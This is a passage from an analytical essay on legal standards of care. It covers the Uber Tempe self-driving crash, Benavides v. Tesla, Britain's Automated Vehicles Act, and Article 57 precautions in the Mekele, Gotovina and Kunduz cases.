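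Uber gave its operators fairly detailed training and rules on their duty of care. Trainees drove at motorised dummies on a closed course, learned to hover their hands over the wheel, and knew they could be dismissed for using a phone while driving. A camera facing the driver in each car also allowed the company to check compliance, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators using phones, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. The Tempe centre alone employed 254 operators. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

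By then she had made the same trip 73 times, according to the NTSB's vice chairman. The agency attributed her distraction to automation complacency, in which people pay less attention as they watch a system that seldom fails. Experiments on vigilance would predict something close to this.

County prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

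### What a second operator would have added

Arizona law already required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbade them to watch video at the wheel. Vasquez was bound by both the care standard and the precise rule, but she still took her eyes off the road.

A law requiring two operators in each car would have bound Uber instead. The company would have been in breach from the first shift with one operator, about five months before the fatal crash, and a police officer could have seen the breach through the windscreen. Uber could have complied easily, since it had used two operators until it wanted more cars on the road.

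The NTSB thought a second person could both spot hazards and remind the driver of their task. The reminder is the more convincing benefit, because few people would stream a television show for 40 minutes beside a colleague. Uber's original second operator was less useful as a lookout, since that person had a laptop to attend to. If two people each miss one hazard in ten, they will both miss only one in a hundred, provided their lapses are independent. But two people who drive the same 11-mile loop night after night are likely to get bored at the same time, so they would probably both miss more hazards than that.

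A law that required only two people in each car would therefore have allowed the old arrangement with the laptop. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, but it told the one in the passenger seat to watch the road as well. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

The Tempe crash strongly influenced the guidance that Pennsylvania published in July 2018. For tests above 25 miles an hour, the state asked for either a second operator or a single operator with enhanced training. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, all six companies testing in the state had obtained permits, which were voluntary, and all used two operators, although a single operator with enhanced training would have been cheaper. The NTSB was told that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval.

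From March 2018, Arizona required a company testing an empty car to send the state a written statement that the car met certain basic conditions, but required no statement if a person was in the car. The state accepted the person's presence as a safeguard without asking what the person was doing, and it had not changed this policy by the time of the NTSB's report.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, a trained employee of the company that built the driving system, George McGee was a customer. On 25 April 2019 he was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road throughout. McGee dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon,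 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The evidence against McGee was strong, and much of it came from him. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom recorded his admission that he, not the car, was responsible for spotting stop signs. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He also pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 mile-an-hour limit that Autopilot applied on such roads. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

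The evidence against Tesla showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but neither sounded a warning nor braked. Tesla told owners in the manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, yet its software let them activate it on a two-lane county road. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which shut Autopilot off after repeated signs of inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

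Benavides's family and Angulo relied on strict liability for defective products, so they did not have to prove that Tesla had been negligent. They argued that the design was defective, partly because of how it monitored drivers, as the legal study site Quimbee explains in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. They also argued that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. Judge Bloom threw out their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the design and warning claims go to trial. She also allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages because a jury could find "reckless disregard of human life", as Fortune (2025) reported before the trial.

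Tesla had a serious argument about causation. The claimants' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. They also accepted that confining Autopilot to highways would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. They responded that he had become complacent because he misunderstood what the system could do. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

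In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). McGee had settled with the claimants separately.

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal reported in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and on 9 July several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla.

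The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there was no basis for punishing Tesla when the driver was mainly responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to set the verdict aside or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

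The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objected to a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry, and listed the appeal as pending. Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, but he named the missing device, a radio receiver. A jury gives no reasons, so an engineer at another carmaker can't tell from the *Benavides* verdict whether to lock out inattentive drivers for a day or a month, confine the system to highways, or rewrite the warnings.

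Each of those measures except the warnings would replace an instruction to the driver with a safeguard that works even if the driver is careless. Product liability can pressure manufacturers to adopt such safeguards without legislation, but legislators can also remove that pressure. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, and Electrek expects the bill's sponsor to have another chance to file it.

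### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish gives a name to what Vasquez's lawyer was describing. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers rather than the people inside, by taking the blame for a failure over which the operator had limited control. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly the aircraft after its speed readings had failed.

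The criminal outcome in Tempe fits her description. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although other people had designed the braking delay, disabled Volvo's safety system, removed the second operator and failed to watch the recordings. However, Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal, and Arizona's governor stopped the company's tests in the state.

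But Vasquez was also partly at fault. She had a brake pedal, a clear view and two to four seconds to react, and she had broken an explicit rule. Elish's argument applies better to the job than to those few seconds, because a supervisor who is able to take control at any moment can still be unable to stay ready to do so for a whole shift. Uber asked one person to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened, and made that person the main protection against faults it expected an experimental system to have.

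The Florida verdict fits less well with the idea that the nearest human always absorbs the blame. McGee's admissions did not end the case. The jury assigned him two thirds of the fault but ordered Tesla to pay more than the entire compensatory award.

The difference is partly due to the kind of proceedings. A prosecutor usually looks for a person whose conduct caused the death, and the driver is the obvious candidate. Billeaud notes that in 2022 California prosecutors charged the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot with vehicular manslaughter over a 2019 crash that killed two people. A product liability claim focuses on the product, so the manufacturer can be liable even when the driver was plainly careless.

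The evidence also differed. Uber's camera pointed at Vasquez and recorded each glance to a tenth of a second. In the Florida case, Tesla told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations. Claimants without such help might find the driver's mistakes much easier to prove than the company's. Fortune also notes that suits over Tesla crashes are often dismissed or settled. One large verdict under appeal is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers are now generally held responsible.

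### The British user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, tries to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. It separates cars that the government has authorised as self-driving from those it has not. In a car without that authorisation, the person at the wheel is the driver and remains fully responsible, however much the car does. McGee's Tesla would fall into this group. The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to mistake such a car for a self-driving one, which relates to the confusion the Florida claimants complained of.

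If the government has authorised the car and the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". They commit no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or hits someone while driving itself. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity covers only criminal law. Anyone the car injures can claim from its insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer can then pursue the manufacturer.

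A user-in-charge doesn't have to watch the road but must respond if the car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set period. The user's immunity ends when that period does, even if the user has ignored the request. The Act in turn requires the car to make the demand noticeable to the user, allow enough time to act on it, and cope safely if the user does nothing.

Under these rules, the Tempe system could not have relied on Vasquez as it did. It gave her 0.2 seconds' notice, and its fallback was to slow down gently, which did not stop it from hitting a pedestrian. The British law replaces an open-ended duty of attention with a much narrower duty to answer a signal. A log can show when the car signalled and when the user took the wheel, so an investigator can check both the warning and the response.

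The narrower duty still depends on how long the driver has to take over. Someone who has been reading for an hour needs time to look up, work out what is happening and take control. The government's draft principles for judging whether a car drives safely do not cover the handover, which it intends to regulate separately.

### Testing a machine for care

Before authorising a car, the government must decide whether the car can drive itself safely and legally. The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision, framed so that authorised cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from the law on human driving, as the Department for Transport notes in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. A British court asks, after the event, whether one person's driving on one stretch of road fell below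 what it would expect of a competent and careful driver, whereas an official who authorises a self-driving car must judge a whole fleet in advance.

The department published a draft statement in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act would have allowed ministers to require more than careful and competent driving, and some respondents to an earlier consultation thought that cars without human weaknesses should meet a higher standard. The department declined to set one because nobody had defined it in a measurable form, and because the department wanted to match a planned United Nations regulation that uses the careful and competent benchmark. It points out that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

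To make the phrase testable, the department broke it into behaviours: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. It drew up ten principles from these behaviours and from some features specific to automated cars. British driving examiners and vehicle certifiers have adapted the framework for assessing learner drivers into a set of competencies for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated cars with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

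The principles still leave a good deal to judgment. One requires a car to take "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" when it meets a hazard, but an engineer needs to know how many seconds count as timely. The Tempe investigation shows how to set that number. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver on that road, at that speed, could have been braking hard 1.9 seconds after the end of the bend. A tester could place a dummy with a bicycle at the same distance and check whether a car brakes within that time.

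The British organisation Thatcham Research carried out much the same experiment. It drove a standard Volvo of the same model, with the factory braking system working, at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

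A test like this is easy to audit, but it covers only one situation. If developers know the scenarios in advance, they can tune their software to pass them, so an authority would have to vary the speed, the lighting and the dummy's behaviour. Automated cars also fail in ways that human drivers do not. For example, the software may discard a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassifies her, which a driving test designed for people would not check. Reporting requirements can mislead as well. California requires companies to report how often their systems disengage, and the NTSB cites the criticism that a company could improve its figures by making its system disengage less readily in dangerous situations.

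Some respondents wanted the government to set a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The department refused, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce meaningful statistics. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. If deaths occur at random, a fleet would have to cover about 600 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was below that average. Two hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take about 60 years to cover that distance. Injuries and minor collisions are more common and would produce meaningful statistics sooner, but the department also doubts the reliability of some local collision records.

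The department instead makes the plausible but unproven assumption that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. The best evidence it cites comes from Waymo, whose driverless cars in the United States had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The department acknowledges that these figures come from one company abroad and mainly show an improvement on the average driver. The Act provides a later check by requiring ministers to publish an annual assessment of how authorised cars perform on the road.

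The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027 (British Insurance Brokers' Association [BIBA], 2026). Ministers cannot apply the benchmark to a car until then.

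## War crimes and claims tribunals: the Gotovina and Mekele cases

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is a treaty on the conduct of wars between states. It is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Article 57 requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and sets out what attackers must do before and during an attack. "Constant care" is similar to "careful and competent" driving, a standard that Britain is still working out how to test cars against.

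Two tribunals had to infer how attackers had behaved from where their weapons landed. The cases concerned an air raid on the Ethiopian town of Mekele and the shelling of the Croatian town of Knin, both in the 1990s.

### Article 57

| Duty | What it requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations | None stated |
| Verification | Check that the target is a military objective without special protection | "Everything feasible" |
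| Means and methods | Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise incidental harm to civilians | "All feasible precautions" |
| Proportionality | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | The advantage must be "concrete and direct" |
| Cancellation | Cancel or suspend an attack on a target that is not military or is specially protected, or one that would cause excessive harm | Applies once this "becomes apparent" |
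| Warning | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians | "Unless circumstances do not permit" |
| Choice of target | Where several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one likely to endanger civilians least | Applies only when a choice is possible |

The duty of constant care is the broadest, since it covers all military operations, while most of the others apply only to attacks. It is also the hardest to turn into orders. A staff officer can write a procedure for verifying a target, but "constant care" adds little to it except a reminder that the duty continues after the last step is complete.

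The first three duties that concern attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The cancellation clause does not specify who must act, so it appears to bind a pilot who sees a school where the briefing described a barracks. Cancelling an attack requires a way of noticing the mistake and a means of stopping the weapon, which a gunner loses once the shell is fired. The article does not expressly require either.

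Whether constant care requires a person to be in control is disputed. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) finds it far from clear that the law demands any minimum of human control over autonomous weapons that keep learning in use. Such a weapon might one day process more information than a commander could and so harm fewer civilians. If so, requiring human approval before each attack, or a human override at all times, might lead to more deaths. Hua prefers to ask whether the weapon will predictably comply with IHL, a test proposed by the legal scholar Alan Schuller, and would add a duty to program it to comply as well as possible.

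Hua's reading fits the wording of Article 57, which describes what must happen and seldom who or what must do it. But Hua also accepts that learning weapons are hard to predict and explain. A planner who cannot predict a weapon will struggle to show that the expected harm was not excessive, so the case for dropping human control depends on evidence about the weapon's behaviour that is difficult to produce.

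### What is feasible

The protocol does not define "feasible", but a 1980 treaty on landmines describes feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty therefore varies with an army's resources. A battery commander with a drone overhead can look at a building before shelling it, whereas one without a drone may have to rely on a map and yesterday's reports.

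That makes the standard fair to poorly equipped forces, but an army that leaves its officers too little time or too few staff to check targets can also say that checking was not feasible. The wording allows a court to ask whether the army could have given them more time, but the court would have to look well beyond the officer who gave the order.

The usual test of what an attacker should have foreseen comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court in The Hague. In December 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties from the attack. They designed the test to assess proportionality, but a similar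 question arises whenever a court examines how an attacker verified a target.

Like the court in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the *Galić* judges did not excuse an attacker who honestly did his best but acted foolishly. They also ruled out hindsight, because the reasonable person in their test knows only what the attacker could have known. A commander who ignores a report on his desk cannot plead ignorance of it, but a court applying the test must first find out that the report existed.

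### Two bomb runs over Mekele

On 5 June 1998, early in their border war, Eritrea and Ethiopia attacked each other's airports from the air. Eritrea sent four aircraft to Mekele one after another, each flown by a single pilot. The first strafed the airport at about 2.45 pm, and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway at about 3.30. At about 5 pm, the third dropped two cluster bombs over the Ayder School and nearby houses, some seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians killed, 12 of them schoolchildren, and 185 wounded in the bombing of that neighbourhood.

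After the war, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held Eritrea liable in its *Partial Award* of April 2004, although it did not believe that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians. Eritrea had not even joined the Geneva Conventions by 1998, so the commission applied Article 57 as customary law, and neither side objected.

Eritrea admitted that the third aircraft had hit Ayder by accident, but said that the fourth had bombed the airport at about 6 pm. The commission found that the fourth had also dropped at least one cluster bomb on Ayder. Witnesses placed the two strikes an hour apart, and one had seen the first and was injured in the second. Video, hospital records and a Reuters report from that day supported their accounts.

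Ethiopia argued that two crews were very unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance, so Eritrea must have aimed at the school. The commission acknowledged that such a coincidence was unlikely. But, as with two operators in one test car, it is that unlikely only if the mistakes are independent, and the commission could think of several reasons they might not have been.

The aircraft reportedly had computers that released the bombs at the right moment once the pilot lined up the target and pressed a switch. Eritrea said it had programmed the two computers for different targets. The commission noted that the programmers and pilots were "utterly inexperienced" and that, in the excitement of the day, someone might have loaded the same wrong data into both. The pilots could also have reprogrammed the computers or dropped the bombs without them. The third pilot might have released the bombs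 too early to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and the fourth might have aimed at the smoke the third had left.

Eritrea also had strong reasons to hit the airport and no reason to start an exchange of bombing raids on towns. Ethiopia's air force was stronger, and Mekele was a 20-to-25-minute flight from Asmara. The commission therefore rejected the claim of deliberate targeting.

On the question of care, the commission accepted Eritrea's choice of target and weapons, and its argument that it had to use some novices because it had very few experienced personnel. The law did not require "precautions that are practically impossible". But two of the three bomb runs had not come close to their intended targets, which the commission took as a clear sign of "a lack of essential care".

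Eritrea's conduct after the bombing made its position worse. The deputy commander of its air force, Colonel Abraham, had seen early news reports. He questioned the third pilot, who said he had hit his target, but did not question the fourth. Nobody inspected either aircraft or its computer, and the commission received no evidence that Eritrea had changed its training or doctrine. Eritrea refused to identify the pilots, although Colonel Abraham conceded that the third had been on his first mission.

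The commission could not determine why the bombs had fallen on Ayder. Eritrea had, or could have obtained, all the critical information but did not produce it. The International Court of Justice had said in 1949 that a court may draw adverse inferences when one state has exclusive control of the evidence. The commission therefore drew such inferences and concluded that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions.

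The finding shows the main advantage of a care standard. Ethiopia had to prove that Eritrea could have taken more care in the attack, but not what anyone had intended or which of the possible errors had occurred. The commission still required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in negligence cases.

The award is less useful to an air force planning its next raid, because the commission never identified the precaution that Eritrea had omitted. It recorded that Eritrea had sent its pilots in from the west, over densely populated parts of the town, so that the sun would be behind them, but it did not say that they should have taken another route. It also did not say that a second person should have checked the target data, an obvious precaution with novice programmers. The award's clearest instruction is to question the crews, examine the equipment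 and correct the training after a raid goes wrong.

The same reasoning would not have helped with most other weapons that landed among civilians in that war either. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission dismissed Ethiopia's claims about indiscriminate shelling in several border districts because it could not relate the shells to the fighting at the time. At Mekele it knew the intended targets from Eritrea's own account, and the third crew had missed by at least four kilometres and the fourth by about seven. *Gotovina* raised the harder question of how to judge a shell that lands 400 metres from a barracks.

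The award also came late for anyone hoping to learn from it. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission* records that the commission heard claims about that front in November 2003 and issued its final damages awards in August 2009, eleven years after the raid.

### Nine hundred shells on Knin

In August 1995 Croatia launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina, a region that Croatian Serbs had held since early in the Yugoslav wars. General Ante Gotovina commanded the Split Military District. On 2 August he ordered his artillery to strike the enemy's front line, command posts and firing positions, "putting the towns of … Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac under artillery fire". On 4 and 5 August his forces fired at least 900 projectiles at Knin, and at least 150 each at Benkovac and Gračac.

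The order could mean that gunners should shell selected military targets inside the towns, as Gotovina's chief of artillery, Marko Rajčić, testified, or that they should treat the towns themselves as targets. To decide between these readings, the trial chamber in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Ivan Čermak, Mladen Markač* (2011) compared where shells had landed with the locations of military targets. It presumed that any shell landing within 200 metres of such a target had been fired at it, and treated shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

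According to the ICTY appeal judgment (2012) and its dissents, at least 50 projectiles landed in parts of Knin that were 300 to 700 metres from any identified artillery target. At least four fell close to the hospital, about 450 metres from the nearest target, and at least one fell near the cemetery, about 700 metres from the nearest target. In Gračac, shells landed near a house some 800 metres from the nearest target.

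According to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, presiding judge Alphons Orie said that Croatian forces had "treated the towns themselves as targets". The trial chamber found that the shelling had driven at least 20,000 people from the four towns. It convicted Gotovina and Mladen Markač, who had led the special police, of taking part in a joint criminal enterprise to remove the Serb population permanently. Members of such an enterprise share a plan and are liable for one another's crimes. Gotovina received 24 years in prison and Markač 18, according to SENSE Centar, a Croatian archive on the tribunal's work.

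The shell counts looked very different depending on the total used. Fifty shells are less than 6 per cent of the 900 fired at Knin. SENSE Centar reported that twelve military experts who criticised the judgment put the share that missed military targets at 4 per cent and saw no intention to hit civilians in that figure. But the trial chamber had established where only some of the shells landed. At the appeal hearing, the prosecution said that the chamber had located a tenth of the impacts and that half of those were in civilian areas, according to SENSE Centar.

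Neither percentage can be taken at face value. The experts' figure counts every unlocated shell as a hit on a military target. The prosecution's figure depends on the located shells being typical, but residents and UN staff were probably more likely to notice and remember a shell near a hospital than one near a barracks.

### Where the 200 metres came from

Three witnesses gave evidence about how far from its target a shell might land. Croatian forces had fired at Knin with 130-millimetre guns from 25 to 27 kilometres away, and with less precise rocket launchers from 18 to 20 kilometres away.

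| Witness | Weapon | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, a Dutch officer and artillery expert | A comparable 155-millimetre gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 metres in range from internal causes, and 18 to 60 metres for each external factor, such as wind |
| Marko Rajčić | A 130-millimetre gun at 26 km | 70 to 75 metres in distance |
| Andrew Leslie, chief of staff of the UN sector in Knin | Guns and rocket launchers, first shot | Within 400 metres is acceptable |

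None of them gave a figure of 200 metres. The trial chamber called its figure a reasonable interpretation of the evidence but did not show how it had arrived at the number. IWPR reported that Gotovina's lawyer, Luka Mišetić, told the appeal judges the chamber had "simply invented" the limit.

A court might have derived a margin of error from Konings's figures, but the result would have depended heavily on the method. He mentioned four external factors: muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density. If each adds 60 metres and all the errors push the shell the same way, it misses by 55 + (4 × 60) = 295 metres. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a typical combined error is the square root of 55² + (4 × 60²), or about 132 metres. If we also assume, crudely, that errors grow in proportion to distance, these figures become about 530 and 240 metres for a gun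 26 kilometres away.

The 200-metre limit was not an absurd guess for a gun, but the same testimony could have supported a limit of 530 metres. Under that limit, the shells near the hospital would have counted as lawful, but the one near the cemetery would not. A general's conviction should not depend on a choice of method that no expert had explained to the court.

### How the appeal judges divided

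All five appeal judges agreed that the trial chamber had erred in deriving the 200-metre limit, as the ICTY announced with its judgment in November 2012. The figure had no link to any evidence, and the chamber had given no reasons for it. The chamber had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it was unclear whether he had considered factors such as wind, but it had not considered them in setting its own limit. It had also applied the same limit to all four towns, although the range varied by as much as eight kilometres from town to town and Konings had said that accuracy falls with distance.

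The judges disagreed about what followed from the error. Without an established range of error, the majority, Theodor Meron, Mehmet Güney and Patrick Robinson, could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target. In Knin, Croatian gunners might also have been shooting at moving vehicles, since a shell had hit a police car and Serb tanks and trucks had passed through the town.

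The majority then found that the remaining evidence could not support the convictions. The order of 2 August was ambiguous, and the artillery reports were sometimes incomplete and written in code. Many witnesses to the shelling had no training in judging where shells were landing. Gotovina had told Croatia's president at a planning meeting that his forces could destroy Knin "in its entirety in a few hours", but the majority thought he might have been describing their capability rather than their intent. Because unlawful shelling had not been established, the majority also reversed the finding of a joint criminal enterprise, and the tribunal acquitted both men.

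Judge Carmel Agius accepted that the 200-metre margin of error was wrong but objected that the testimony behind it remained valid. No witness had given an error above 400 metres, and Leslie's figure of 400 metres was for a first shot. In his view, a court could still rely on impacts 450, 700 and 800 metres from any target. Agius accused the majority of raising the margin of error "ad infinitum", so that nobody could prove an indiscriminate attack from impact sites unless a court had first fixed a range of error. He also asked how gunners accurate enough to hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres.

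Judge Fausto Pocar saw the 200-metre standard as a presumption in Gotovina's favour, since it treated every shell that landed within that distance of a military target as lawful. He wrote that if the standard was wrong, the majority had a duty to state the right one. He asked whether that was 400 metres, 100 metres or none, or whether the court should have applied the principles of IHL directly, including the duty to take precautions, without a set distance. He concluded that the judgment "contradicts any sense of justice".

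Agius's argument is stronger on the most distant impacts. Even the majority accepted that there was no evidence of moving targets in Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac, so passing vehicles cannot explain a shell 800 metres off in Gračac. Only a very large aiming error, a faulty shell or an unidentified military target could explain it, and no witness had described an error that large.

Leslie's 400 metres is not an upper limit either, because he had not testified as an artillery expert and had described an acceptable miss, not the largest possible one. Gotovina's side calculated that only 13 impacts fell outside that distance, and the prosecution did not contest the number. The point about first shots weakens the prosecution's case in another way. Gunners normally correct their aim by having someone watch where earlier shots land. Any Croatian observers could also have spotted moving vehicles,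 and without observers the hundredth shot may have been little better than the first. The trial chamber could not establish whether anyone was observing Knin on the first day.

The majority had good reason to hesitate, because a criminal conviction required proof beyond reasonable doubt. But it gave trial judges no guidance on how to use impact evidence in later cases, and it expressly took no position on whether using weapons with particular ranges of error would be lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court left drivers in a similar position in *Pokora* when it withdrew a precise rule and returned to asking what was reasonable.

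### What the acquittal decided

The indictment alleged unlawful attacks on civilians and civilian objects as one of several acts of persecution, a crime against humanity. The prosecutors had not charged Gotovina with breaching Article 57. The acquittal therefore means that the prosecution had not proved unlawful attacks, and it leaves open whether the Croatian artillery took all feasible precautions.

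An inquiry into precautions would instead have examined whether the gunners had observers or could have posted some, whether they measured the wind, and whether it was reasonable to fire rockets into a town from 18 kilometres away when more precise guns were available. A force might fail on all of these counts without intending to harm any civilian, much as the Eritrean air force did.

The trial chamber came closest to such an inquiry in its finding on Milan Martić, the Krajina Serb leader. Croatian gunners had fired twelve 130-millimetre shells at his apartment and more at another place where they thought he might be, both in residential areas. The chamber accepted that he was a lawful target but found the attacks disproportionate. The appeal majority gave this finding little weight because the chamber had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made any finding about damage or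 casualties. Agius replied that the chamber did not need findings on casualties, because it had relied on the number of shells, the type of gun, the distance, the times of firing and the residential surroundings. The wording of Article 57 supports his conclusion, since its test is the harm an attack "may be expected to cause".

### Records in the attacker's hands

A court that wants to use distance as a test needs evidence of how the weapon performs at the range and in the weather in question. With that evidence, it could use probabilities instead of a single cut-off. A shell that lands 210 metres from a target is little better as evidence of the gunner's aim than one that lands 190 metres away, but many shells landing 700 metres away would be strong evidence. The *Gotovina* trial chamber lacked detailed evidence on the conditions, and the precision of its figure made that hard to see.

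Without a numerical standard, a court has to reconstruct what the attacker knew and did, mostly from the attacker's own files. The two tribunals treated gaps in those files in opposite ways. In the Mekele case, Eritrea lost partly because it had withheld its pilots' evidence and had not examined its computers. In Gotovina, incomplete and coded artillery reports helped the defence, because the prosecution had to prove its case and the judges resolved the doubt in favour of the accused.

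Both results follow from the type of proceeding. A commission deciding between two states can count a state's silence against it, while a criminal court must be far more careful about doing so when a person faces 24 years in prison. This is a problem for a care standard, because bad records are least likely to count against the individuals who made the decisions.

Article 57 does not require an attacker to keep records. A control requirement could fill that gap by obliging gunners to log the intended coordinates of each shell, the weapon, the weather data and any observer's corrections. Such a log would show what the gunners aimed at, but not whether the target was chosen carefully, and an army could still refuse to hand it over. Producing the log need not be difficult, since the target lists shown to the *Gotovina* court gave positions in ten-digit coordinates, which are precise to within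 a metre.

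## The Kunduz air strike

Investigators of the air strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, had much better evidence than the tribunals that dealt with Mekele and Knin. They had the radio traffic, the aircraft's video, a log from the command post and the testimony of all four people who were in the post.

On 4 September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein ordered two American jets to bomb a pair of stolen fuel tankers. The bombs also killed villagers who had come to collect fuel. Klein commanded a base of about 1,500 soldiers in the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force supporting the Afghan government. Much of the public detail about that night comes from *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), in which Germany's federal prosecutor (the Generalbundesanwalt) explained why he closed the case.

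### From the hijacking to the bombs

At about 3.30 pm on 3 September, Taliban fighters seized the tankers, which were carrying petrol and diesel for an ISAF supplier, and killed one of the drivers. By 6.15 pm the tankers were stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river, seven kilometres from the German base. The fighters phoned for reinforcements and went to a village mosque to demand help. Villagers, some from more than ten kilometres away, came on foot and by car with fuel cans.

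Klein had reasons to worry about the tankers. Insurgents in Afghanistan had used tankers or other trucks as bombs five times that year, and in July he had received a warning that a Taliban group planned to drive vehicle bombs into his base. His quick reaction force was away, after the heaviest fighting German troops had yet seen in Kunduz, and could not return before noon the next day.

| Time | Event |
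|---|---|
| 8 pm | An informant tells German special forces at the base about the hijacking |
| 9.55 pm | An aircraft that was on another task starts looking for the tankers |
| 12.15 am | The aircraft finds them, with about 100 people on the sandbank according to a later military investigation |
| 12.30 am | The informant reports that armed insurgents are emptying the tankers and that no civilians are present |
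| 12.48 am | The aircraft runs low on fuel and leaves |
| 1.04 am | Klein's air controller tells ISAF headquarters that the Germans have "troops in contact" |
| 1.08 am | Two American F-15s arrive, and their video reaches the command post nine minutes later |
| 1.40 am | Klein orders the strike |
| 1.49 am | The F-15s drop two 500-pound bombs |

Klein saw the tankers, two smaller vehicles beside them and a group of people on the screen. His air controller, a sergeant, estimated that the group had up to 70 people. The crew of the first aircraft reported rifles and rocket launchers but could not tell whether everyone was armed. Klein could not make out any weapons.

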